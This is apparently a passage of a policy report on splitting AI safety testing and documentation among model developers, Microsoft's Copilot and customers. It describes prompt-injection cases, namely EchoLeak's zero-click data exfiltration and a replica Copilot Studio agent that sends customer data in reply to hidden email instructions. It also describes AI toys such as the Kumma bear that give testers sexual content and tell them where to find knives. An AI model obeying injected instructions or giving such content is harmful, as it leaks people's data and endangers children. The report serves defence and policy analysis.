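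Gray Swan used strong attacks, so these rates are much higher than a user would encounter in ordinary email. They still imply that attacks almost always failed on some of the simulated tasks and quickly succeeded on others. If every attempt had the same independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and the actual figure was much lower. A customer can't tell from the system card which kind of task Copilot's work resembles.

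A customer also could not combine the two companies' results, even if Microsoft published its own. If 5% of attacks fool the model and Microsoft's filters miss 10% of attacks, multiplying the rates gives an overall success rate of 0.5%. That figure is correct only if the attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to get past the filters, and an attacker would look for attacks that do both. Measuring the real rate would require testing the model and the filters together.

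Anthropic has done this for one of its own products. It tested Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, with extra safeguards around the model, and reported in November 2025 that attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. The test differed from Gray Swan's, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the safeguards' effect. Anthropic judged that even 1% was a meaningful risk. A customer of the extension could still use the figure to decide whether to accept that risk.

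Microsoft has already run the test, and better documents would help. If Microsoft published each model's success rate after one attempt and after many, the insurer could decide whether Copilot should read messages from strangers at all. Microsoft could also add the missing link to the Opus 4.5 system card.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the AI security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they called EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could use it to make Copilot send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

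Microsoft announced the flaw that June and fixed it in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. In an assessment included in the vulnerability's record on GCVE (2025), a public database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but concluded that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was "total".

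In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer and writer Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out of the system. Willison had already seen the same kind of attack work on a dozen other products.

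OpenAI trained the models Copilot used at the time, but Microsoft connected them to people's mail and files and decided what Copilot could do with their answers. A test of the models alone might have shown that they sometimes obey hidden instructions, but it could not have shown that a stranger's email could lead to the loss of a company's documents. A model that never obeyed such instructions would also have prevented the attack, but the results for Opus 4.5, which came out months later, suggest that no such model was available.

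INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the only vulnerable product and does not list a model. A customer who followed Microsoft's references to OpenAI's documents would have been looking for this vulnerability in the wrong place.

EchoLeak was mainly an engineering problem. In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) described the layers of defence it uses against such attacks. Some are probabilistic, such as a detector that usually recognises a hidden instruction. Others are deterministic, meaning they follow a fixed rule whatever the model does, such as blocking known methods of getting data out. A deterministic rule is the better defence against the final step of an attack like EchoLeak because an attacker's instructions can't change it, but it protects only against methods Microsoft already knows about.

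According to Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot, the company also hired Casaba Security to test nine Copilot implementations, partly against OWASP's list of the main risks in language model applications, and "promptly addressed and resolved" the findings. Aim Security wasn't part of that work, so Microsoft still depended on an independent firm noticing this flaw and choosing to report it.

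Customers now have more control over the combination. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes two recent additions. One lets an organisation stop Copilot from using external email when it answers prompts. The other blocks prompt injections in email, but it comes with Plan 2 of a separate security product, Defender for Office 365. An insurer that doesn't know why external email is dangerous has little reason to use the first or pay for the second. A Copilot card could have helped by listing what each feature reads, who might have written that material, and where the feature can send information. Microsoft could have published such a list before EchoLeak without helping attackers much, since they can learn most of it by using the product.

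### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore-based toymaker, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that held spoken conversations using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of Kumma and other AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The testers reported that Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags in a house, though it sometimes also advised asking an adult in the same answer.

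In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information about sex or drugs and then changed the subject, but its safeguards failed in longer ones. According to AFP, the researchers talked to the toys for up to an hour, and Kumma discussed sexual topics in graphic detail. It also asked about the user's preferences.

Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects that Kumma answered in the same tests. It seems to rely partly on OpenAI too, since Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish which model Grok ran on, so the difference may come partly from the model. But the difference also fits their conclusion that toymakers were adding their own safeguards and that these varied in quality.

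OpenAI doesn't let children under 13 use ChatGPT. When PIRG asked why it let other companies put its models in toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content. It also said it provides tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues replied that it was unclear whether toymakers had to use the tools or were using them.

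Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy. A spokesperson told NPR (2025) that the developer had violated OpenAI's policies. Futurism reported that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then withdrew all its products and began a safety review.

The suspension could not have solved the whole problem, because FoloToy also let users choose other companies' models through a web page. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from the French company Mistral. OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes these instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would mislead anyone using the entry to compare models. It also classes the case as direct harm to children, although the conversations PIRG published were with its own researchers.

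Kumma soon returned to sale. According to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI had removed its own model from the toy but could not control what replaced it.

In March 2026, PIRG tested how AI companies check the developers who sign up for their models. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

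FoloToy was also claiming to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. PIRG couldn't determine whether the claim was false or the company had regained access another way, perhaps through a new account. Similarly, Google prohibits developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that their sellers claimed used Gemini.

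OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against developers who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. These are real safeguards, but PIRG had found the problem in Kumma by buying the bear and talking to it.

PIRG repeated its tests for Christmas 2026 with seven toys. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two others, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters also became less reliable as the conversations went on. The bunny had also given explicit answers the year before, when Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review".

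FoloToy evidently could make a safer bear, which suggests that testing was the main thing missing in 2025. Before selling Kumma, the company needed to hold hour-long conversations with it, using every model it offered. A stricter usage policy would probably have changed little, because OpenAI's policy already prohibited what happened.

Some documents would have helped parents, however. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations and experts wrote to toymakers asking for more openness, and complained that companies don't make clear which language models they use (Fairplay, *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, 2026). In March, US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate deceptive marketing of AI toys (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026).

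OpenAI could also have used a document from FoloToy. Anthropic's sign-up question about minors takes almost no effort to ask, and the answers give a model developer a list of products to check. A company could lie, but the developer could then suspend it more easily if somebody found its toy in a shop.

### Claude in the Maven system

Outsiders could buy Kumma and test it, but they can't do that with Maven, the system Palantir supplies to the US military to help it identify targets. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. In that arrangement, Anthropic was the model developer, Palantir the product deployer and the Pentagon the customer.

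According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision.

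Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Both companies could be right. Amodei's statement is not evidence of whether Claude contributed to the strike. If the military's records still described the school as something else, a model could have summarised them perfectly and still contributed to a terrible result. Palantir's software could also have worked as designed. But a statement from one of the companies involved that there is "no evidence" is weaker than a finding by investigators who have seen the records.

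The human decision that Amodei mentioned is also hard to assess from outside. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. But at that pace, the number of reviewers and the information they had would matter more than whether an approval step existed.

Anthropic's system card couldn't have covered any of this. Anthropic might usefully have tested whether Claude notices that a source is old, but it did not choose the sources or set the pace. After the strike, the most useful document would have been a log of whether Maven had sent Claude anything about the school, how old that material was, what Claude returned and who approved the target. Palantir or the Pentagon may have such a log. The military has good reasons not to share it with a supplier, but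 those reasons don't apply to official investigators.

Civilian documentation rules offer little help, because the White House memo on buying language models exempts national security systems and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. That leaves the contracts between the parties, which the public generally can't read.

Claude's position has changed since then. In October, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon, with no operational impact. Shortly afterwards, Sankar told an interviewer that Palantir still works with Anthropic and that he doesn't regret it, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the system kept working after the swap, only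 new tests of the whole system could establish whether the new model handles old or contradictory intelligence any better.

### Severe risks after the tests are over

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and they test for loss of control. Product deployers and their customers then keep changing what the model can access. Suppose a drug company connects Copilot to its laboratory records, builds an agent that can order materials, and uses Copilot Tuning to fine-tune a model on its own research. The February card describes Microsoft's tools for all three, but none of the nine risk tests it lists concerns severe dangers. Microsoft advises customers to "exercise caution" with agents in sensitive fields where their actions are irreversible or have serious consequences.

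No company is clearly required to repeat the developer's severe-risk tests in this case. The developer may not know about the changes. The drug company's fine-tuning would almost certainly fall below the one-third threshold in Microsoft's framework and EU law. Connecting a database or a purchasing system uses no training computation, so it could never reach the threshold, even if it greatly changed what the model could do.

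For most companies, the added danger is probably small. Developers run many severe-risk tests with filters off, which leaves some margin for later changes. The drug company's scientists can also open the laboratory records without Copilot. New tests are much easier to justify if fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, or if the customer has specialist data and equipment that the developer's testers lacked. OpenAI treated the new setting as a reason for new tests when it put GPT-6 Astra in its own dots agents.

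Additions by a customer can create less extreme risks. In July 2025 the security firm Zenity Labs built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio and that had served as a flagship example of the product. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that an email with hidden instructions could make the replica reply to an attacker with customer data. The demonstration took no data from McKinsey's clients, and the article's writer is wary of security firms that exaggerate their findings, but he still found the report "sobering reading" for organisations that plan to introduce such agents.

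The replica had all three parts of Willison's combination, and the builder of an agent chooses at least two of them when deciding what data the agent can access and whether it can reply. The insurer creates the same conditions if it gives its chatbot access to policyholders' records and lets it answer email. The insurer then has to do its own testing, because neither Microsoft nor the model's developer knows that the chatbot has access to those records.

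To help others decide when to test again, a developer could document which changes would make its severe-risk results unreliable, such as adding particular kinds of tools or any fine-tuning that affects refusals. Microsoft could show this information to customers where they turn those features on. Someone would still have to run the tests. Microsoft or the developer would be better placed to do this than the customer, since a company that fine-tunes a model to read invoices won't have a biologist to check it for weapons risks.

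### Who reports incidents to whom

Researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft, which fixed it and published a numbered vulnerability record. This reporting process worked because software companies had used it for decades and one company could repair the fault. It is less suited to a failure such as a false summary, which may have no single cause and may not recur when somebody repeats the request.

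If Copilot invents a clause in the insurer's supply contract, the employee can report it to Microsoft with the thumbs-down button. The February card doesn't describe any way for that report to reach OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft may well pass on serious problems privately, since it has good reason to want better models, but customers can't learn from the card when it does so or whether they will hear the outcome.

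Reporting laws cover only parts of this chain. The incident-reporting rules in California and New York mainly concern catastrophic harm and would not cover an invented clause or an unsuitable teddy bear. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but business customers will have to inform the seller only if the tool is high-risk. None of these rules clearly requires Microsoft to report an ordinary Copilot failure to Anthropic.

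Developers also need to pass warnings to the companies that use their models. When OpenAI corrected Astra's test results in September, a company that had copied the old figures would have learned of the change only if it checked the card again or OpenAI contacted it. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, no rule seems to have required OpenAI to explain the case to Mistral or ByteDance, whose models could power the same bear.

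Privacy makes reporting harder even between companies that want to cooperate. Anthropic would ideally have the full prompt to investigate the invented clause, including Microsoft's standing instructions and the dozen emails Copilot added, and the exact model version. But the emails belong to the insurer and may contain personal data about its supplier's staff, so Microsoft can't simply forward them. Microsoft could try to reproduce the mistake with invented documents and send those instead, but the mistake may disappear when the text changes. The insurer could also agree to share the original material for one investigation, provided that Copilot had recorded which model wrote the summary.

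## Arguments and proposals about who should document what

When Copilot invents a clause in an insurer's contract, the model developer, Microsoft and the insurer each have some of the information needed to explain the error. Researchers, lawyers and trade groups disagree about which company should be mainly responsible for looking for such failures. Most of them write about responsibility for safety in general, but their arguments bear indirectly on documentation because the company that has to test for a risk is usually the one that can document it.

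### The case for the model developer

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream safety is the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Upstream safety concerns dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make a bomb.

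The case for giving the model developer the main duty of documentation is strongest for risks that come from the model itself. The developer knows what was in the training data, can test the model without its filters, and can retrain it if the results are bad. Developer testing is also efficient, because every company that builds on the model can use the results. If Anthropic tests whether Claude will help with weapons, for example, those companies don't each have to repeat the test, which most of them would do less well.

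But a developer can't foresee everything other companies will do with its model. If the law held it responsible for all of their actions, the developer might protect itself by forbidding useful changes, such as fine-tuning of any kind. The developer also couldn't document the insurer's file permissions, however strict its duties were.

### The case for the product deployer

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, makes a well-known case for looking beyond the model when assessing safety. Its main example is phishing. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the linked page, which is not shown to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing any phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all.

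They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that never helped an attacker would have to refuse to help with bioengineering at all. The model lacks the context to tell an attacker's questions from a legitimate researcher's, and better training can't supply it.

This is a good argument about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly limit it to that. They think it applies less strongly to problems such as prompt injection and bias. They also accept that models should refuse to produce content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They exclude overreliance on wrong legal or medical advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. An insurer worried mainly about invented contract clauses therefore can't conclude from the essay that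 the model's own error rate is unimportant.

The essay also supports a duty on the deployer alone less than its title might suggest. Many of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fall to neither the developer nor the deployer. An email scanner, for example, can block phishing links no matter who wrote the email or with what tool. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they think developers should bear some of the social costs because developers profit from the benefits. They would also have outsiders lead much of the red teaming, since a developer that builds a powerful attack with its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something dangerous.

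*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that people have to decide which is best in each case. Events since 2024 support this reply. Developers have obtained some of the missing context by checking who their users are. OpenAI, for example, does this before it gives security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. Only the developer can carry out that decision, even though it depends on the customer.

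### Small firms

A duty on product deployers would cover many more companies than a duty on model developers, and some of those companies are tiny. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines companies that modify another company's model. It counts both fine-tuning and "scaffolding" (building software around a model to extend what it can do) as modification. It excludes companies that use a model as it is, so it covers only some product deployers.

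Companies that build on another developer's model can undo that developer's work, for example by weakening the model's refusals, but may not know enough about the original model to realise it.

Williams and colleagues compare three responses. Governments could regulate the companies that modify models, perhaps by requiring them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This addresses the problem directly, but the companies are numerous, varied and spread across the world, and regulation tends to cost small firms disproportionately. Governments could instead require model developers to limit risky modifications. That involves far fewer companies, but a regulator might have no power to act when a developer's limits fail. Or governments could add no new rules, clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This costs the least but may not be enough.

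They recommend guidance for everyone now and some rules for model developers, with direct rules for other companies only where those companies can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. That order is sensible for severe risks, but it is a less convincing reason to excuse small firms from ordinary documentation, which takes far less time and money than testing for severe risks. A firm with five employees could spend an afternoon writing down which model it uses, what data its product reads and what the product can do, but it might never be able to afford a biologist to test for weapons risks.

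### Dividing duties by role

BSA, a trade group for business software companies, wants each company's responsibilities to fit its role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* would call Anthropic the developer of Copilot's Claude models, Microsoft the "integrator" and the insurer the "deployer".

According to BSA, each company has information the others lack, and deployers are often best placed to review the output, arrange human oversight and receive complaints. BSA compares role-based duties to privacy law, which gives different duties to companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that process it for them.

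The advantage of BSA's division is that no company has to document something it can't find out. But what a company knows depends partly on what it has to ask. Microsoft could learn more about Claude's training if its contract required Anthropic to disclose more. If lawmakers base each company's duties on what it knows today, they may make the present gaps in knowledge permanent. BSA's division also doesn't assign anyone to test the companies' parts together, which is the task that matters most for prompt injection. It only describes what each company knows about its own part. BSA's members sell integrated products, so they have an interest in how lawmakers assign that testing.

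Teichmann (2026), in the law journal article *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, starts from principles instead of present knowledge and would divide duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. For example, the more a company controls the design or operation of an AI system, the more responsibility it should have for preventing harm. He also says the developer's model card should feed into the integrator's documentation of the finished system, and information from logs of the system's use should go to the companies further up the supply chain.

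The four principles can point to different companies. FoloToy controlled what went into its teddy bear and could easily foresee that children would talk to it for an hour, but OpenAI was far better able to test a chatbot. Teichmann gives good reasons for both companies to have duties, but his principles don't determine how much testing OpenAI may leave to a toymaker.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises lawmakers to identify each harm precisely, along with the actor best placed to prevent it. Benjamin Laufer, a researcher who studies how companies share the work of building AI, thinks looking for a single best-placed actor is the wrong approach. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he argues that lawmakers should ask what each company needs to contribute and how a rule for one will change what the others do.

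### A model of two companies and a regulator

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used a game-theoretic model, a mathematical description of how self-interested parties respond to one another. They found that a weak safety rule for deployers alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

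The two main players are a model developer and a product deployer. In the simplest version, they make choices only about safety, in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer's model, the deployer's product or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the deployer gets the rest, 1 − δ.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level β₀.
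4. The deployer raises safety to a final level β₁, or leaves the market.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has left, both get nothing.

Revenue is *r* times the final level of safety, so customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost rises with the square of what it contributes, which means that contributing twice as much costs four times as much. The profits are:

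Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Deployer: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Without a floor, the developer's most profitable contribution is δ*r*/2*c*₀ and the deployer's is (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁.

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each company contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves a profit of 0.1875.

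Now the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product was already at 0.5. But the developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 or leave the market, so it can stop investing in safety. The deployer then has to supply all 0.49 itself:

Deployer's profit: 0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.245 − 0.2401 = 0.0049

That is almost nothing, but better than leaving. The developer spends nothing and earns 0.245, up from 0.1875. The deployer has almost doubled its contribution, but the product's safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

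The loss of safety can be larger. With a floor of 0.38, the product is 24% less safe than without the rule. The developer contributes nothing and earns 0.19, still slightly more than before the rule. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by investing as it did originally.

This example holds the revenue split fixed. In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation for the 0.49 floor, the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue, and the deployer only breaks even. Each contributes 0.245, so safety again ends up at 0.49. The researchers prove that, in this version of the model, some weak floor backfires for any fixed split that gives both companies a share.

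### When floors on both companies help

The equations give these results for other floors, with the same costs and an equal split:

| Safety floor | Developer contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
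| 0.5 for the model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict minimum safety standard that applies only to the product raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer in business, and the deployer makes no profit. This gives a specific reason to worry about small firms, since a rule for deployers can transfer their profits to a much larger supplier.

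With floors for both companies, the product is equally safe and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't reach this result through a promise alone. If the developer contributed 0.5 and trusted the deployer to match it, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it did without the deal. The floors protect each company from the other contributing less than it promised, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device".

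The researchers prove that both companies gain when the regulator sets both floors slightly above what the companies would have chosen anyway, but floors can also be too high. In the example, doubling the last pair of floors, to 1 and 2, would leave both companies with no profit, and raising the floors further in the same proportion would drive both companies out of the market.

Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which companies invest in both performance and safety. They solved nearly 50,000 games with different floors and revenue splits, and again found that weak floors aimed mostly at the deployer could backfire. When only the deployer had a floor, the developer tended to invest in performance and leave safety to the deployer. In a separate example with three deployers in different fields, a floor for deployers alone made two of the three products less safe.

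### What the model leaves out

Laufer writes that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law and can't show whether lawmakers should use audits, taxes or liability. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety as a number, that the companies always obey, and that the deployer can't make the AI model less safe, although fine-tuning sometimes does.

The model's most important assumption is that the two companies' contributions add together, so a deployer that spends enough can replace any safety work the developer skips. Microsoft could do this for some risks, for example by adding filters for prompt injection, but it couldn't find out what was in Claude's training data. A real developer also sells to thousands of companies, so a weak rule that covered only a few of them probably wouldn't lead it to cut its safety work.

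The model does not include documentation, but one could infer from it that if the law required only product deployers to publish risk documents, a model developer might publish less and expect its customers to do the testing. This is plausible, but there is little sign of it so far. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about safety than the EU's minimum list requires, and they have their own reasons to do so, such as reassuring customers.

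Documents may also work differently from the safety investments in the model. In the equations, the developer's work doesn't change the deployer's cost of each further improvement, but a detailed system card makes the deployer's testing cheaper by showing where to look for problems. If documentation does lower that cost, a duty on the developer could lead the deployer to do more, which strengthens the case for duties on both. Even so, lawmakers can reasonably conclude from the model that, before they require a document from one company, they should ask whether another will use it as an excuse to write less.

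### Product-specific cards for agents

The most direct proposal is for each company that sells an agent to write a card about the agent itself. The card would list the models and versions the agent uses, what it can read and do, when it asks for approval, and how often it failed in tests.

The product deployer would write the card, since nobody else can test the whole product before release. At present, usually nobody would check the card, but an outside firm could repeat some of the tests, and independent researchers could check many of the claims by using the product.

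Testing accounts for most of the cost of documenting risks, and it has to be repeated whenever the model changes. OpenAI sent 50,000 simulated emails to its dots agents, and a small vendor couldn't match that for each update. But it could run a few hundred realistic tests and publish the number of tests along with the results, which would improve on a list of risks without scores.

A few model developers already publish system cards for their own agents. Microsoft has run many of the tests needed for a system card on Copilot Cowork, so it would mainly have to publish the results.

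### A table that names the responsible company

A product card could also include a table that assigns each risk to a company by name. For the insurer's use of Copilot with Claude, it might look like this:

| Failure | Who tests for it | Who publishes the result | Who acts when it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude helps someone make a pathogen | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Copilot obeys instructions in a stranger's email | Anthropic tests the model; Microsoft tests Copilot | Microsoft, for each model | Microsoft |
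| Copilot invents a clause in a contract | Microsoft with typical documents; the insurer with its own | Microsoft | The insurer reports it; Microsoft investigates |
| Copilot shows salaries to the wrong employee | The insurer | The insurer, in its internal assessment | The insurer |

The companies would have to agree on each row, and any rows they couldn't agree on would be the most useful to know about. Writing the table takes little work compared with testing. The legal side may be harder, because a company that explicitly accepts responsibility for a risk is easier to blame later.

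The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which contains procedures for auditing the security controls of companies that build applications on AI models. Under these guidelines, each application provider is accountable for the controls in its own infrastructure and products. A companion guide, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), explains how model developers can implement the controls across 18 domains.

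This approach has an advantage over a table written by the companies themselves, because an auditor can check whether each company has done its part. But if nobody is responsible for testing the combined product, it can leak data even when both companies pass their audits. None of Microsoft's Copilot cards includes a table that assigns individual risks to Microsoft, its model suppliers and its customers.

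### Partnership on AI's guidance and reports from use

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023. The guidance asks developers that offer advanced models through an API to give other companies clear documentation of suitable uses, limitations, ways to reduce risks and safe development practices. Partnership on AI later expanded the guidance to cover companies that adapt models, host them or build applications.

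Developers would also publish a "key ingredient list", which can include a model's computing power, size, architecture and approach to training data. Before developing a model, they would write a "pre-systems card" setting out how they plan to test it. After release, they would tell regulators and partners about critical incidents. These incident reports could be more useful to Microsoft than another long system card, because the company would learn about new problems without having to look for them.

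The guidance is voluntary. Partnership on AI recommends that developers let outside experts test their models, but these tests would not check whether a developer has followed the guidance. Many of the disclosures it requests resemble what large developers already publish in system cards. The pre-systems card is more unusual, and would make it harder for a developer to change its plans quietly.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the same organisation, covers what happens after a model's release. It recommends sharing information about how people use models, supporting research on effects such as job losses and energy use, reporting incidents and policy violations, and publishing summaries of user feedback.

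They also suggest that application companies are well placed to collect information about use, while model developers may be better at combining and publishing it. In the Copilot case, for example, Microsoft could count how often users report an invented fact, and Anthropic could compare that rate with the rates in other products built on Claude. If the problem appeared in all of them, the model would be a likely cause, but if it appeared only in Copilot, Microsoft's search or instructions would be more likely.

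Pratt and Tanjaya found that model developers collect some of this information but generally don't share it. Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude were an early exception. Companies worry about privacy, trade secrets and legal trouble, and there is no agreed standard for who should report what. They write that the result is often "finger-pointing". Aggregated figures would avoid many of the privacy problems, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as an invented fact. Outsiders would also need some access to the underlying records to check the totals.

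### Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework

The first version of the OECD's questionnaire on AI risk management produced 25 reports in its initial round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with a simpler format and new material on agents. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now each focus on the questions relevant to their role. For example, OpenAI could describe how it evaluates models, while Microsoft describes how it tests applications built on them.

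Each organisation writes its own report and has to update it every year. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check whether the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. An organisation can lose its listing if someone discovers that it provided inaccurate information.

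During the pilot, the OECD estimated that a report would take three to four hours to complete. That is short enough to be realistic for a small firm, but it only gives a company time to describe tests it has already run, not to run new ones.

When the new version launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Salesforce. Anthropic and Apple had not. Organisations have since submitted reports, which the OECD has begun to analyse in *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*. The framework has wider support than most of the alternatives, probably because it requires so little. It would be more useful to Copilot's customers if it included one more question for application developers: which outside models do you use, and where can customers find your tests of each?

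### The Appia Foundation's specifications

The Appia Foundation is trying to create evidence for companies to pass along the supply chain. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced Appia on 17 June. Appia's initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Siemens, but not Anthropic or Apple.

Appia's specifications will have two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other with material for assessing whether a company meets them. The specifications will be divided into modules, and each company will need only those relevant to its role. If OpenAI shows that GPT meets a module, Microsoft can reuse that evidence for Copilot and assess only the parts it built.

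This could reduce costs considerably, especially for small deployers that can't repeat a developer's tests. It could also mean that someone other than the company that wrote the document checks it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a system in which third parties check whether companies conform to standards. Appia's members also include Armilla AI, whose chief executive says shared criteria would help insurers price AI risk. Insurers would have a financial reason to notice when the evidence is poor.

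Nemko Digital, another founding member of Appia, said in June that members would write the specifications in working groups over the following months. So the companies that will have to meet the requirements are helping to write them, along with firms such as Nemko that sell assessments. This is common in technical standards, and the members know more than outsiders about what is practical. But they also have an incentive to choose requirements that their products already meet. Appia is also voluntary, so unless customers, insurers or governments insist on it, it lacks the penalties that make a floor effective in Laufer and colleagues' model.

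Evidence also needs limits on its reuse, because many test results stop applying when a company changes the model or its tools. Appia's working groups could specify which changes invalidate each kind of evidence. Microsoft would then know what to retest before switching its customers to another model.
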